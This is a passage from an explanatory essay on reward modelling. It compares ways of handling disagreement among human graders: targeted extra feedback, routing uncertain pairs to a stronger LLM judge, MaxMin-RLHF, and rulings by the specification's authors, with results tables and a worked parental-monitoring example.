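The parent's request might never be selected for more labels. If the policy writes A and B about equally often and the reward model scores A slightly higher, the two conflict little, even though the graders are tied. If the policy nearly always declines and the reward model gives a higher score to explaining the software, the request could be selected even if every grader agreed about it. More labels would settle the question if the original ten were misleading, but if graders really are divided, even a thousand more would only measure the division more precisely.

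In the experiments, the policy and the reward model were trained on different categories of harm, so the reward errors came from missing data, which is the problem this method suits. On a safety dataset where lower scores are better, ordinary PPO scored 3.92. Extra feedback on randomly chosen responses lowered the score to −0.64, and the same amount of feedback on high-conflict responses lowered it to −2.90. The method also beat random selection on helpfulness.

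The "human" feedback came from reward models and GPT-4o, so the study didn't test how people would respond to these cases. Stricter thresholds, which select fewer responses for feedback, gave better results even when those responses were chosen at random. With random selection, the score improved from 2.27 at the loosest safety threshold to −0.64 at the strictest, which used fewer labels. More feedback should not make a reward model worse, so something other than the choice of responses must explain part of the improvement.

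### Asking a stronger AI judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send comparisons the reward model is uncertain about to another model instead of to people. Their reward model compares two responses directly and outputs a margin, which avoids the arbitrary constants that can make an ensemble's scores differ without any real disagreement. It also estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If the distance is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, decides which response is better or declares a tie.

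This router deliberately separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues route only on uncertainty from limited data because, they point out, a judge may not help much where human preference itself is split. Their formula also weights each training pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference. As in the earlier calculation for ensembles, this weighting makes contested items look more certain than lopsided ones, so contested kinds of request with plenty of labels are among the least likely to reach the judge.

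Routing clearly improved the accuracy of the rewards:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | Time by uncertainty | Time at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but at about 540 seconds, routing by uncertainty was still 1.5 points ahead of routing at random. The gains in the trained policy were smaller. With 18.3% of pairs routed by uncertainty, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. Routing a similar number at random gave 28.5%.

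If the parent's request is unusual enough to reach the judge, the judge's verdict replaces the split among graders. Xu and colleagues convert a win into a probability close to 1. If that probability were 0.99, the margin would be 4.6, but an even split should give a margin of zero. Only a tie verdict would preserve the even split, and the judges in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner on most pairs that divided people. Stronger reasoning may not help. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made models significantly worse at modeling disagreement when annotators varied a lot.

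A strong judge can still help when the graders were careless or when a close reading of the specification would settle the matter. But the judges often disagreed with each other in the stress test of the Model Spec, which suggests that a strong judge can't settle how to apply a rule that the specification leaves open to interpretation.

### Training for the worst-off group

When people want different things, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose keeping their preferences apart. Their method sorts raters into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own group, and repeats. The policy then maximizes the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

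$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average and updates the policy in that group's favor.

Suppose one group values A at 1 and B at 0, the other values them the opposite way, and this is the only prompt. Without the KL penalty, the best policy writes each answer half the time, even if one group is nine times as large. Answer D suggests parental controls that the teenager knows about. If both groups value it at 0.7, the best policy always writes D. The method is attractive because it rewards a compromise that a majority vote would miss. But if both groups valued a vague answer at 0.51, the method would also choose that over an even mixture of A and B, so the objection about blandness applies here too.

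The guarantee also has two limitations. The formula averages over prompts before it compares the groups, so good results on recipes could offset the privacy group's losses on every request to monitor a teenager. The formula also needs both groups' rewards to be on a common scale, which comparisons between responses don't provide. Adding 3 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can make the other group the worst-off at every step. A developer would need to set a common scale, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the reference model.

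Chakraborty and colleagues show that one pooled reward model can fail a minority. As the ratio of simulated users in two groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The evidence for their remedy, a max-min policy, is weaker. Across three pairs of groups, that policy beat the starting model in 55.6% to 60.0% of comparisons by the smaller group's standards, while policies trained on pooled 10:1 data won 45.0% to 46.0%. But the max-min method appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Its gain over a pooled model trained on equal numbers, which is the fairer comparison, was 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts the standard error of one win rate is about 7 points. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

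The method needs labels that identify the rater, a separate reward model for each group, and a decision about how many groups there are. It also magnifies grouping mistakes. If the raters who answer at random form a cluster, much of the training will optimize the policy for their answers.

### Letting the specification's authors decide

The people who wrote the specification can clarify what they meant. Suppose they rule that the assistant may explain monitoring the teenager knows about, but may not help with secret monitoring. Then A violates the specification, B and D comply, and the developer can relabel the item. If nine in ten graders apply the new rule correctly, the margin in favor of B is about 2.2, whether or not they agree with the rule.

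A ruling works best when a rule is unclear, although in Berlin and Swanda's experiments detailed rulings helped people less than they helped AI judges. Rulings also take up the rule writers' time. The 5,000 responses in the stress test alone produced about 2,100 disputes, so the rule writers would have to rule on kinds of cases rather than individual disputes, and check that graders apply each ruling as intended.

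When raters disagree because their values differ, a ruling settles the label but doesn't end the disagreement. Like a penalty or an average, it overrules some raters, but it is written down, so they can read and contest it. A ruling can also be a bad one, as the CPR example showed.

| Response to a split | Too few labels | Careless graders | Unclear rule | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
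| Weight by reliability | Little help | Best use | Adopts the majority's reading | Treats a minority as unreliable |
| Ask people about selected cases | Best use | Helps if the new graders are careful | Helps only if they can rule on it | Measures the split |
| Ask a stronger judge | Helps | Helps | Helps if close reading settles it | Substitutes the judge's view |
| Train for the worst-off group | No help | Can give noise a veto | Mistakes readings for values | Best use |
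| Ask the authors | Settles the case | Settles the case | Best use | Settles only the label |

A developer has to find out which column applies. The repeat test described earlier exposes careless answers, and recruiting more graders shows whether the split persists. It takes little extra work to ask each grader which passage of the specification they based their choice on. If graders who prefer A cite the rule on good intentions and those who prefer B cite the rule on privacy, the specification's writers have to state which rule takes priority.
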